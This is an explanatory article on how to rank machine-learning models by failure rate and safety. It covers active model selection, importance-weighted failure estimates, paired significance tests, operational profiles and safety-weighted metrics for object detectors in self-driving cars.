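*NEX* (2026) scores each language model by its own neuron activity on unlabelled problems instead of using votes. Models that share mistakes therefore can't outvote a good model, but the tester needs access to the neurons. The scores had an average correlation of 0.778 with accuracy, and the top-ranked model was on average 2.67 percentage points less accurate than the best one.

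### Combining the vote with a few labels

Newer methods treat the vote as a first guess that labels can correct. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, built such a method, called CODA. It keeps a table for each model that records how often the model gives each answer for each true label. CODA fills in the tables at the start by treating the models' combined prediction as the truth, and then repeats three steps:

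1. Work out from the tables the probability that each model is the best.
2. Find the input whose label would reduce the uncertainty about the best model the most, and ask a person to label it.
3. Update the tables with that label.

The value of labelling input x is its expected information gain:

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(P) - \sum_{c} \pi(c \mid x)\, H(P^{c})$$

P is the list of each model's probability of being the best, and H is the entropy of P. Entropy is high when many models have similar chances and zero when one is certain to be the best. P^c is the list that would result if the label of x turned out to be c, and π(c|x) is the current probability of that label. CODA can use each new label to decide which input to have labeled next, whereas SDS chooses all its inputs before any are labeled.

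Kay and colleagues compared CODA with five other methods on 26 tasks. After each of the first 100 labels, they measured the gap in accuracy between the best model and the one each method favoured, then added up the gaps. CODA had the lowest total on 18 tasks. In more than half of the tasks, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best. On iWildCam, with a different set of models from Hu and colleagues', the average gap was 2.0 points for CODA and 2.9 for random labelling.

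CODA did badly on two tasks, both with very uneven classes. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the average shortfall was about 22 points, compared with under 4 when the sentences to label were chosen at random. CODA overestimated how evenly balanced the two answers were, and after about 70 labels it selected a model that gives the same answer to every sentence. This could matter to a carmaker whose pictures contain far more speed limit signs than stop signs, although CODA did well on other uneven collections, including iWildCam.

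A wrong first guess might also persist, because at the default settings each row of a model's table starts with a total count of at least 4 and each new label adds only 0.01. Kay and colleagues chose small updates for stability, but a tester may want larger ones if most of the candidates are near-copies of a poor model. CODA is also designed to find the best model, so it may devote few labels to ranking the others.

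Other recent methods suit different needs:

- *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) estimates each classifier's actual performance, which a buyer needs if even the best model might not be good enough. Its estimates had 5.1 times less error than those from the labelled data alone.
- *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) adds statistical rules for when to stop collecting data. An existing method that reached similar quality used up to three times as many samples.
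- *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) chooses which prompts people should annotate in order to find the best language model.
- *CoEval* (2026) ranks language models without labels, giving more weight to prompts that separate the models and to judge models that agree with the rest of the panel. This raised the Spearman correlation from 0.88 to 0.95 for 13 models, but a judge that is right when the others are wrong would lose influence.

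With only three models, the carmaker can check the vote directly by having people label a few dozen random pictures on which one model disagrees with the other two. If the outvoted model is often right, the carmaker should label a larger random sample of the pictures on which the models disagree, instead of ranking by the vote. The pictures already labelled can count towards that sample.

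## Turning failure counts into a ranking

Once people have labelled the tests, the carmaker can count each model's failures and rank the models by that count. The ranking depends on how the testers chose the inputs, and with only a few dozen failures per model it may also be due to chance.

### Why the yield of a search is not a failure rate

A fuzzer searches for inputs that make a model fail. If it finds 300 failures in 1,000 attempts, the search has a 30% success rate, but the model may fail far less often on the road. Suppose all the attempts used images of dim, tilted road signs, which make up 0.1% of the images a car's camera records. If the model fails on 30% of those and on nothing else, its failure rate in use is 0.03%.

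The search can distort a ranking because it doesn't exaggerate every model's failure rate by the same factor. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. A hundred such faults together cause 0.02 failures a year, while a single fault that appears every five years causes 0.2. If model A has the hundred rare faults and model B has the single common one, a thorough search makes A look far worse, although B fails ten times as often.

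Covering more kinds of input doesn't solve the problem. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a self-driving car can go through every scenario on a list and still have an unknown chance of crashing in a random scenario.

### Two ways to estimate the failure rate

The simplest remedy is operational testing, which takes the share of failures among n random inputs from the profile O_p:

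$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x_i), \qquad x_i \sim O_p$$

where c(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. When failures are rare, most of these tests are passes, and the estimate is poor unless n is very large.

*Importance weighting* lets the tester draw inputs from another distribution, q, that contains more of the difficult cases, and then corrects for the difference:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{O_p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c(x_i), \qquad x_i \sim q$$

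If night pictures are ten times as common in the tests as on the road, each night failure counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the test distribution q can produce every input that occurs in use and makes the model fail, because weighting can't correct for kinds of input that the tests leave out.

The tester also has to know q, which rules out most fuzzers. Nobody can work out the probability that DeepHunter will arrive at one particular picture after a long chain of alterations. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, get round this with a search whose probabilities are known by design. They tested agents, which are networks that control a simulated car or humanoid:

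1. Draw a starting situation x from the profile.
2. Use a second network to predict the chance f(x) that the agent will fail. Keep x with probability √f(x), and otherwise draw again.
3. Run the agent, and count a failure as 1/√f(x) instead of 1.
4. Average the counts over all runs, and multiply by the average of √f over many situations drawn from the profile. This needs no further runs.

The predictor learns from earlier versions of the agent, which fail more often. Random testing needed a median of 110,000 episodes to make the humanoid fall, and a search guided by the predictor needed 33. Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than finding one failure, but the method made that practical for the humanoid too, whereas random testing had taken more computation than training the agent.

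If the finished agent fails in ways that its earlier versions didn't, the predictor gives those situations a low f and the search seldom visits them. The estimate will then usually be too low, and occasionally much too high when one such failure turns up with a huge weight. A predictor trained only on earlier versions of A could therefore flatter B. One warning sign is a small *effective sample size*,

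$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

where w_i is the weight of test i. It equals n if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single test dominates.

Ordinary searches can still help because they can supply the many examples of failure that importance weighting needs to learn where to sample (*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2020). The method in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) adapts its sampling as it runs. On four simulated systems that make a series of decisions, its estimates were more accurate than those from random sampling or earlier importance-weighting methods.

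### Comparing two models on the same inputs

Suppose A and B both run on the same 2,000 inputs, and A fails on 60 and B on 80. If these were two separate samples, the usual test would compare the gap of one percentage point with its standard error:

$$z = \frac{0.04 - 0.03}{\sqrt{0.035 \times 0.965 \times \frac{2}{2000}}} \approx 1.7$$

Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 9% of the time, so the evidence for A is weak. But both models were tested on the same inputs, and they both fail on 40 of them.

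| | B fails | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 40 | 20 |
| A passes | 40 | 1,900 |

Only the 60 inputs on which one model fails and the other passes can separate them. If the models were equally good, these should split about evenly. *McNemar's test* measures how far they are from doing so:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(40-20)^2}{40+20} \approx 6.7$$

The p-value, the chance of a split at least this uneven if the two models were equal, is now about 0.01. An exact calculation, which treats each of the 60 inputs as a fair coin toss, gives 0.013. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of language models on medical scanning, uses the exact calculation when two models' outcomes differ in fewer than 25 cases. With five such cases, even a 5–0 split gives a p-value of 0.06.

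The carmaker would need about 2.3 times as many inputs for each model to measure this gap equally well with separate samples. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a median ratio of 2.15 across 40 pairs of language models.

The size of a model's lead is a poor guide to whether the lead is statistically significant without the number of inputs that only one of the two models fails. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives two examples in which one model leads by ten correct answers. In the first, the leading model alone is correct on 11 inputs and the other model alone on 1, which gives an exact p-value of 0.006. In the second, the counts are 25 and 15, and the p-value is 0.15. A small gap is therefore easier to confirm between models that agree on most inputs, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020)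 shows for language tasks.

### The same totals by day and by night

Suppose that half of the 2,000 inputs are daytime pictures and half are night pictures, and that the car is used by day 95% of the time.

| Model | Day failures | Night failures | Total | Failure rate in use | Harm score if a night failure counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (1.0%) | 50 (5.0%) | 60 | 1.20% | 3.45 |
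| B | 4 (0.4%) | 76 (7.6%) | 80 | 0.76% | 4.18 |

A's failure rate in use is 0.95 × 1.0% + 0.05 × 5.0% = 1.20%. B's is 0.76%, so B ranks above A. McNemar's test gave good evidence that A fails less often on an equal mixture of day and night, but this car will not be driven in that mixture.

If a night failure does ten times as much harm, the night term needs a factor of ten. A then scores 0.95 + 2.50 = 3.45 and B scores 0.38 + 3.80 = 4.18, so A again ranks above B. The factor of ten is a judgement about harm and can't be calculated from the failure counts. Object detection has its own severity scores for this judgement.

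The carmaker can rank the networks without exact values for the night share or the harm factor. If failures aren't weighted by harm, A has the lower failure rate only if more than 18.75% of driving is at night. With 5% night driving, A has the lower harm score if a night failure is more than about 4.4 times as harmful as a day failure. But an estimate of the night share may be too rough to determine the ranking. If 15 out of 100 randomly chosen moments of driving are at night, the 95% interval for the night share is about 9% to 23%, which includes 18.75%.

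Reweighting also makes the comparison less precise. Each day picture now has a weight of 1.9 and each night picture 0.1, so the 2,000 inputs have an effective sample size of about 1,100. B's lead of 0.44 points depends mostly on 14 daytime failures. That lead is less than two standard errors even in the best case for B, where A also fails on all four day pictures that B gets wrong. A's lead in the harm score is also less than two standard errors. To confirm B's lower failure rate, the carmaker should collect more daytime pictures, even though most failures happen at night.

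### What zero failures show

A model that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 2,000 tests drawn independently from the profile produce no failures, the carmaker can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.15%. A perfect score on the 12,630 GTSRB test images would put the rate below 0.024% if the images were independent. They show only 421 physical signs, so the result could only show that fewer than about 0.7% of signs cause an error.

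Passing without a single failure is also a harsh requirement. To show a rate below one in 10,000, a model has to pass about 30,000 tests in a row. A model that fails half as often as the limit allows would manage this only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for a test that tolerates some failures:

$$n \ge \left(\frac{z_\alpha s + z_\beta s_0}{p_0 - p}\right)^2, \qquad s^2 = p(1-p), \quad s_0^2 = p_0(1-p_0)$$

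Here p₀ is the limit, p is the rate the tester expects, α is the accepted risk of rejecting a model that meets expectations, and β is the accepted risk of passing one whose rate equals the limit. The z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 for risks of 5%. If p is half of p₀, n is about 31.5/p₀, or 315,000 tests for a limit of one in 10,000.

Showing that catastrophic failures are rare enough can take an impractical amount of testing. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car that must crash less than once in 100 million miles. Showing that it meets this requirement takes at least 100 million miles of test driving, and the 3/n bound requires 300 million miles without a crash. *SceML* (2021) cites an estimate that it would take almost 8 billion kilometres of driving to show that a self-driving car fails less often than human drivers.

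Ranking two such models takes even more tests. If A fails once in a million inputs and B twice, with no failures in common, the carmaker needs roughly 24 million shared inputs for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. With 2,000 inputs, both models will almost certainly have zero failures and should be ranked as tied. Importance weighting can reduce the number of tests, but only if someone can predict where the failures are.

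### How certain each rank is

A *bootstrap* shows how much a ranking depends on the particular inputs in the suite. The program draws 2,000 inputs from the original 2,000, allowing repeats, and ranks the models on the new set. It does this perhaps 1,000 times and reports, for each model, the range of ranks that covers 95% of the results.

Suppose C fails on 84 of the inputs, including 34 that B gets right, and B fails on 30 that C gets right. A would come first in about 99% of the new sets, but B would beat C in only about two thirds of them. The carmaker should then report A as first and B and C as tied for second.

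Comparing many models produces false winners. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would give nine or ten "significant" differences on average. The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. With three models there are three comparisons, so the exact p-value for A and B rises from 0.013 to 0.04, still below 0.05. *MRI-Eval* applies the correction to its nine question categories but not to its overall comparisons of models. *Maya a1* (2026) makes no correction, but requires a p-value below 0.01 and a gap of at least five percentage points, both fixed before the researchers computed the results. A minimum gap is sensible for a buyer too, because in a large enough test suite, even a difference too small to matter will be "significant".

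The bootstrap doesn't show how the results would change if a random test generator ran again, so to measure that the carmaker has to repeat the whole search several times with the same budget and compare the models run by run. If A has fewer failures than B in nine of ten runs, the p-value from a two-sided sign test is 0.02, and it rises to 0.11 if A has fewer in only eight.

However, repeated runs on the same seeds don't provide new evidence about other seeds. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three language models each read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals ten times. This produced 267 valid answers, but the effective sample size could be anywhere from 9 to 267. The table shows their estimated failure probabilities, first counting every answer and then counting each chemical once.

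| Model | Every answer | Each chemical once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.05–3.6% | 0.4–33.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.2–12.6% | 11.9–41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.9–37.7% | 32.7–56.4% |

The models are in the same order in both columns, but the clear gaps between them disappear in the second. These ranges reflect only different starting assumptions in the statistical model, so the full uncertainty is larger. For the same reason, a bootstrap on road signs should resample whole signs instead of single frames.

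### Reliability assessment with an operational profile

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the method of dividing the input space into small cells, which Zhao and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. They estimate a classifier's failure probability as

$$\lambda = \sum_{i} Op_i\, \lambda_i$$

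where Op_i is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong. The method has four steps:

1. Make the cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same label.
2. Estimate how often each cell occurs by smoothing the distribution of the collected data.
3. Test the model on random inputs from each cell.
4. Add up the weighted failure rates, and combine the uncertainties into an upper bound.

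In a simple example, a classifier sorted points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. It got 1.8% of the ordinary test points wrong, but its estimated failure probability was 0.49%. Weighting all the cells equally would have given 0.30%. The profile raised the estimate because the errors were concentrated near the boundary between the classes, where points were also common.

The 0.49% may be too low. If a cell contains no labelled point, the method takes the model's most frequent answer as the correct label, so it counts no errors in a cell where the model is always wrong. The reported upper bound of 0.4899% is also suspiciously close to the estimate of 0.4891%. Either the figures labelled as variances are standard deviations, or the calculation left out a square root and the bound should be about 0.9%.

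Photographs would need far too many cells, so Dong and colleagues compress them with a variational autoencoder and test only a sample of cells. On CIFAR-10 they compared a normally trained network with one trained to resist adversarial examples. The second had a higher test error, 16.3% against 8.5%, but a lower estimated failure probability, so held-out accuracy and the reliability estimate rank the two networks in opposite orders. The researchers assume that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, so the estimate favours a network that copes well with small random changes to pixels, whether or not such changes are common in use. In a wheeled robot that reads traffic signs, training the detector to resist adversarial examples cut its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a large loss can make a model less reliable overall.

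For language models, the profile can be the mix of tasks that users bring. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two older models, on two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o was right about 91% of the time on one set and 55% on the other, and Sonnet 4.5 about 90% and 84%. If the second set makes up 10% of use, Sonnet leads by two percentage points. At 90% it leads by 26. (Rankings of language models can also change with the settings of the evaluation, such as the layout of the prompts.)

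Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also simulated the effect of using the wrong profile. With small samples, the true profile gave a smaller error than one based on dataset sizes. With ten times as much data, the true profile gave a larger error under all four statistical methods they compared. The larger error is probably due to chance, so the simulation is little help in estimating how much a wrong profile increases the error.

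A model that ranks first in such a comparison may still not be good enough to use. In an invented example from Zhao, a customer-support service is acceptable only if fewer than 2.5% of its conversations contain a serious failure. Its estimated rate is 1.8%, but the 95% upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support accepting it.

### Modelling where a system will operate

All of these methods need someone to supply the profile. Engineers usually start from an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as types of road, weather and time of day. It lists which conditions can occur but not how often. Wiesbrock's report, published in September 2026, adds the frequencies to produce a *probabilistically extended ontology* (PEON), a structured list of the things and conditions in the domain with a probability for every combination.

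Without the frequencies, two careful testers can measure different accuracies for the same model. In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, so its accuracy is 94% on a test suite of 90% cats and 10% dogs, but 86% if those proportions are reversed. With Germany's mix of about four cats to three dogs, its accuracy is 90.7%.

A railway has too many combinations of conditions for anyone to list their probabilities by hand. Instead, the modeller states how common each condition is on its own, for example that 40% of lines are freight lines, and describes the links between conditions, such as high-speed lines having gentler curves. A program then computes a joint distribution that fits both. It draws test cases from that distribution and replaces general terms with numbers, such as 87 km/h for a "fast" car, so that testers can build the scene in a simulator.

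A PEON can also be used to correct the results of existing tests. The tester assigns each test to a class and weights it by how common the class is in the PEON compared with the test suite, as in the day and night example. This works only if the failure rate is about the same throughout each class. If "night" includes both lit streets and unlit lanes, and the suite has too many lit streets, the weighted rate will still be wrong.

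Even a correct average can hide a serious failing. Wiesbrock describes a detector that must miss no more than one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million, so with equal numbers of each it roughly meets the limit on average. The remedy is to apply the limit to each group separately. A carmaker could likewise rank detectors by the miss rate for their worst group.

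There is still little evidence for the method. Wiesbrock and Grossmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, tested an object detector on suites that covered every combination of two, three or four conditions, and the results did not reproduce the developer's quality figures. That is a good reason to include frequencies, but it doesn't show that a modeller will estimate them correctly. A railway research project, AI-LOK, has tried out a rudimentary PEON but has not yet fully compared it with conventional testing. Several of the distributions in the railway demonstration are uniform because nothing better was available. A carmaker with recordings from its own vehicles can check the modelled frequencies against them before using the model to rank A, B and C.

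## Weighting errors by how dangerous they are

Multiplying the weight of every night failure by ten still gives a missed child the same weight as a missed parked van. Most work on finer weights concerns object detectors, the networks that find cars, cyclists and pedestrians around a vehicle. A carmaker buying a detector will usually see the candidates ranked by average precision, which doesn't account for how dangerous each error is.

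### Average precision

An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. The 3D detectors used in driving also estimate the object's distance and often its speed. To score a detector on one class of object, say cars, a tester does the following:

1. Set a threshold and ignore every box with a lower confidence.
2. Match the remaining boxes to real cars. On nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, a box is correct if its centre lies within a set distance of a real car's centre. The benchmark uses limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.
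3. Compute precision (the share of boxes that match a real car) and recall (the share of real cars that have a matching box).
4. Lower the threshold and repeat.
5. Average the precision values, weighting each by the gain in recall since the previous threshold:

$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Suppose there are four real cars and the detector outputs five boxes, which are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, from most to least confident. Each correct box raises recall by 0.25, and the precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75, so average precision (AP) is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75), or about 0.69. The detector misses one car, and AP is the same whichever car it misses.

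*mAP* is the mean of the average precision over all classes. Missing a pedestrian can lower mAP more than missing a car if the test contains fewer pedestrians, but mAP ignores where they are, so a pedestrian in the vehicle's path gets no extra weight over a parked car 45 metres away.

### A criticality score for each object

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a *criticality* between 0 and 1. They assume that the vehicle and the object both keep their current velocity, and compute the distance d between them now, the distance r at their closest approach, and the time t until then. The distance score is

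$$\kappa_d = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d^2}{D_{max}^2}\right)$$

The scores κ_r and κ_t have the same form, with limits R_max and T_max. If the object and the vehicle are moving apart, both are zero. The three scores combine into

$$\kappa = 1 - (1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

Safety-weighted recall and reliability-weighted precision then replace the usual counts with sums of criticality:

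$$R_S = \frac{\sum_{TP}\kappa'}{\sum_{TP}\kappa + \sum_{FN}\kappa} \qquad\qquad P_R = \frac{\sum_{TP}\kappa}{\sum_{TP}\kappa' + \sum_{FP}\kappa'}$$

TP stands for the objects the detector found, FN for those it missed and FP for boxes with nothing in them. κ is calculated from an object's true position and velocity, and κ′ from the detector's estimates. R_S and P_R both have a maximum of 1. Missing a dangerous object lowers R_S. Falsely detecting a car just ahead lowers P_R, because it could make the vehicle brake unnecessarily. *Critical average precision* (AP_crit) is average precision computed from these two measures.

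In an invented scene, a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian in its lane. One parked car is at the roadside ahead, and the moving car has already passed another. The table lists each object's criticality under two sets of limits. The wide limits are D_max = 30 m, R_max = 20 m and T_max = 8 s, which Ceccarelli and Montecchi use in an illustration. The narrow limits are 30 m, 5 m and 4 s, also within the range they tested.

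| Object | Distance | Closest approach | Time until then | κ, wide limits | κ, narrow limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 15 m | 1 m | 1.5 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Parked car ahead | 40 m | 4 m | 4 s | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Parked car behind | 24 m | moving apart | – | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Suppose one detector misses only the pedestrian and another misses only the two parked cars, and their other estimates are exact. With the wide limits, the first has a safety-weighted recall of 1.35/2.35 = 0.57 and the second 1.00/2.35 = 0.43, so the first ranks higher even though its error would cause the car to hit the pedestrian. With the narrow limits, the scores are 0.42 and 0.58, and the order reverses.

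The wide limits fail here because a single high score makes an object critical, and with R_max at 20 metres almost everything along the road has a high κ_r. Ceccarelli and Montecchi's example includes a line of cars that score near 1 just because they pass close beside the vehicle.

Assuming constant velocity causes the opposite problem. A car 35 metres ahead at exactly the same speed gets a criticality of zero under both sets of limits, although it might brake at any moment. Ceccarelli and Montecchi considered including acceleration but left it out because small errors in estimating it would greatly distort the result.

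### Which detectors changed place

Ceccarelli and Montecchi ran nine detectors on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes and scored them on cars only. Two of the detectors used cameras and seven used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They tried 1,500 combinations of the three limits. The AP_crit ranking differed from the AP ranking in 567 combinations with a matching distance of 0.5 metres, and in 1,425 with a matching distance of 4 metres.

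The table shows the two leading detectors, REG1.6 and SSNREG, at some of the settings that changed the ranking most. REG1.6 has the highest AP at every matching distance.

| Matching distance | D_max, R_max, T_max | AP, REG1.6 and SSNREG | AP_crit, REG1.6 and SSNREG | REG1.6's place by AP_crit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 20 m, 20 m, 8 s | 0.722, 0.717 | 0.7895, 0.7903 | 2nd |
| 1 m | 20 m, 25 m, 10 s | 0.837, 0.835 | 0.8769, 0.8806 | 2nd |
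| 2 m | 10 m, 35 m, 8 s | 0.874, 0.872 | 0.8837, 0.8912 | 4th |
| 4 m | 20 m, 25 m, 4 s | 0.889, 0.886 | 0.9264, 0.9293 | 3rd |

REG1.6 drops to fourth place at 2 metres, but the detectors in second and third place lead it by only 0.0002 and 0.0001. SSNREG's lead is larger and appears in all four rows, though it never exceeds 0.0075. In these settings the weights mostly reordered nearly tied detectors, and the two camera detectors stayed at the bottom.

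AP_crit is usually higher than AP because it gives less weight to distant cars, which are the hardest to detect. A vendor could therefore raise a reported score by choosing favourable limits. For both REG1.6 and the camera detector PGD, the highest scores came from limits of 25 metres, 5 metres and 2 seconds, which Ceccarelli and Montecchi say may be impractically small. They recommend deriving the limits from the intended use, then choosing the detector that scores best under them. This is a good safeguard as long as the buyer fixes the limits before seeing any results.

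Two of the measure's designers later helped compare it with another metric, PKL, which measures how much a planning program's intended path changes when the program receives the detector's output instead of the true positions. In *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024), PKL and the criticality measures had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32 across 894 scenes. The highest correlation was 0.60, in scenes with at most four cars from which the researchers had deleted some correct detections.

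In one scene at a junction, criticality and PKL ranked two detectors in opposite orders. The detector that reported two phantom cars just in front of the vehicle did worse on criticality but had a nearly perfect PKL. Oddly, deleting the nearest real car from the other detector's output slightly improved its PKL score. Rønnestad and colleagues conclude that testers should use both metrics, but they had no collision data, so the comparison can't show which is more accurate.

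### Does the box cover the object?

A detector can also find an object and put it in the wrong place. If the box is a metre too near, the vehicle brakes early, but if it is a metre too far away, the vehicle may brake too late. Standard scores penalize both errors equally. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, propose "uncompromising spatial constraints", which require the predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the vehicle. The score for a matched pair of boxes is

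$$USC = \frac{\text{Area}(P \cap G)}{\text{Area}(G)} \times \left(\prod_{i \in \{c,l,r\}} \frac{\lVert v_G^i \rVert}{\max(\lVert v_P^i \rVert, \lVert v_G^i \rVert)}\right)^{1/3}$$

The first factor is the share of the real object G that the predicted box P covers in the camera's view. The second uses the distances from the vehicle to the nearest (c), leftmost (l) and rightmost (r) corners of each box. If the predicted box covers 90% of a truck and all three corners are 25% too far away, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A box that covers the truck completely and lies no farther away scores 1.

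An enormous box right in front of the vehicle would also score 1, and an object that the detector misses doesn't affect the score because it has no matching box. Liao and colleagues therefore average USC with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) to get USC-NDS. NDS is half mAP and half a set of measures for errors in position, size, direction, speed and other attributes. For objects within 10 metres, PGD had a higher mAP and NDS than FCOS3D, another camera detector, but a lower average USC.

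They also compared the metrics with collisions in a driving simulator. A car had to park itself while a pedestrian crossed its path, and it braked fully whenever the detector reported an object within braking range. They ran 12 detectors 100 times each, varying the pedestrian, the timing and the lighting, and correlated each metric with the collision rate.

| Metric | Correlation with collision rate (absolute value) |
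|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| Average USC | 0.814 |
| USC-NDS | 0.925 |

This is the most relevant kind of evidence for a safety metric, but there is little of it. If the 12 detectors were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.75 to 0.98 for USC-NDS and 0.43 to 0.94 for NDS, but ten of them were retrained versions of PGD, so they were not independent. The advantage of average USC over NDS is too small to be meaningful. A simple emergency brake in a car park is also a much easier case than a planner in traffic.

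In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) cite this simulation as support for the metric but do not repeat it. They also print a different formula for the distance factor, apparently by mistake. It never penalizes a box for being too far away, so testers would do better to use the earlier version. Their new evidence comes from SparseDrive, a network that detects objects and plans a path. They trained it with a related measure, EC-IoU, which rewards overlap between the boxes and gives more weight to the parts of the object nearest the vehicle. The table shows averages over ten training runs for each version of the network.

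| SparseDrive version | NDS | EC-IoU | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.43% | 42.46% | 0.111% |
| Moderate weight on near parts | 51.68% | 43.15% | 0.086% |
| Strong weight on near parts | 51.46% | 43.25% | 0.078% |

NDS ranks the version with the highest collision rate first and the one with the lowest last, while EC-IoU ranks all three correctly. The researchers trained two of the versions to do well on EC-IoU, so this result is stronger evidence that the training helped than that EC-IoU can rank unrelated detectors. A collision here means that a planned path ran into a road user in a nuScenes recording, where nobody could react to the vehicle.

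The same paper claims too much when it converts a better detection score into fewer accidents. It estimates that roadside sensors would cut collisions at a junction from 5.48 to 2.67 a year, assuming a correlation of −0.8 between detection scores and collisions. The formula requires the variation in collision rates between detectors, but the researchers used the random year-to-year variation expected at a constant level of risk. They acknowledge that the estimate depends on strong assumptions.

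### Adding the severity of injuries

Two metrics that appeared online in December 2025 also estimate how badly someone would be hurt. The older one, *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025), dates from a 2020 conference. It multiplies ordinary scores for detecting and tracking objects by a factor for the worst collision that a missed object could cause. The factor is 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a likely death. The score also falls if the detector is slow to notice an object that is already too close.

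In an example from KITTI, another collection of driving recordings, a detector finds five of nine objects and reports no false ones, so its precision is 100%. One of the objects it misses is a cyclist. The researchers raised the speeds in the recording so that a collision would follow, and the safety score is 0. Precision ignores missed objects by definition, so this contrast is easy to produce. The detector's recall was only 56%, low enough to concern a careful buyer even without the safety score.

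Their comparison of three older detectors is more useful for ranking. Each cell gives mAP followed by the safety score.

| Scenes | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.51, 0.48 | 0.64, 0.46 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Simulated motorway | 0.21, 0.14 | 0.09, 0.11 | 0.04, 0.19 |
| Simulated crossing | 0.35, 0.20 | 0.12, 0.14 | 0.09, 0.16 |
| Simulated country road | 0.60, 0.78 | 0.30, 0.52 | 0.14, 0.79 |

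On the motorway, RRC moves from last place to first. Volk and colleagues explain that it found the fewest objects overall but the most objects relevant to a collision. It still found only 4% of all objects, and all three networks' safety scores fall in the lowest category, "insufficient, high risk of fatality". A buyer should therefore reject all three networks for motorway use, regardless of their ranking.

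The newer metric, EPSM, comes from the same group. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, argue that the earlier score counts much the same problem twice, because late detection and collisions are strongly correlated. EPSM gives each object a criticality c, based mainly on the time to a collision or near miss, and multiplies it by a severity from accident statistics to get a weight w. The object score is

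$$S_{obj} = 1 - \frac{16w_0 + 4w_1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} w_i}{16c_0 + 4c_1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} c_i}$$

The factors of 16 and 4 are meant to stop many harmless successes from hiding one dangerous miss. This works only if the largest weights come first, but the paper describes sorting them in increasing order. Objects that the detector finds presumably add nothing to the top line.

EPSM then combines the object score with a score for lane detection, S_lane, in a way that gives more influence to the worse of the two:

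$$S_p = 1 - \left(\frac{(1-S_{obj})^5 + (1-S_{lane})^5}{2}\right)^{1/5}$$

A final step adjusts the result because the two tasks affect each other. A missed car is more dangerous if the vehicle has also misjudged its lane and may drive into the car's path.

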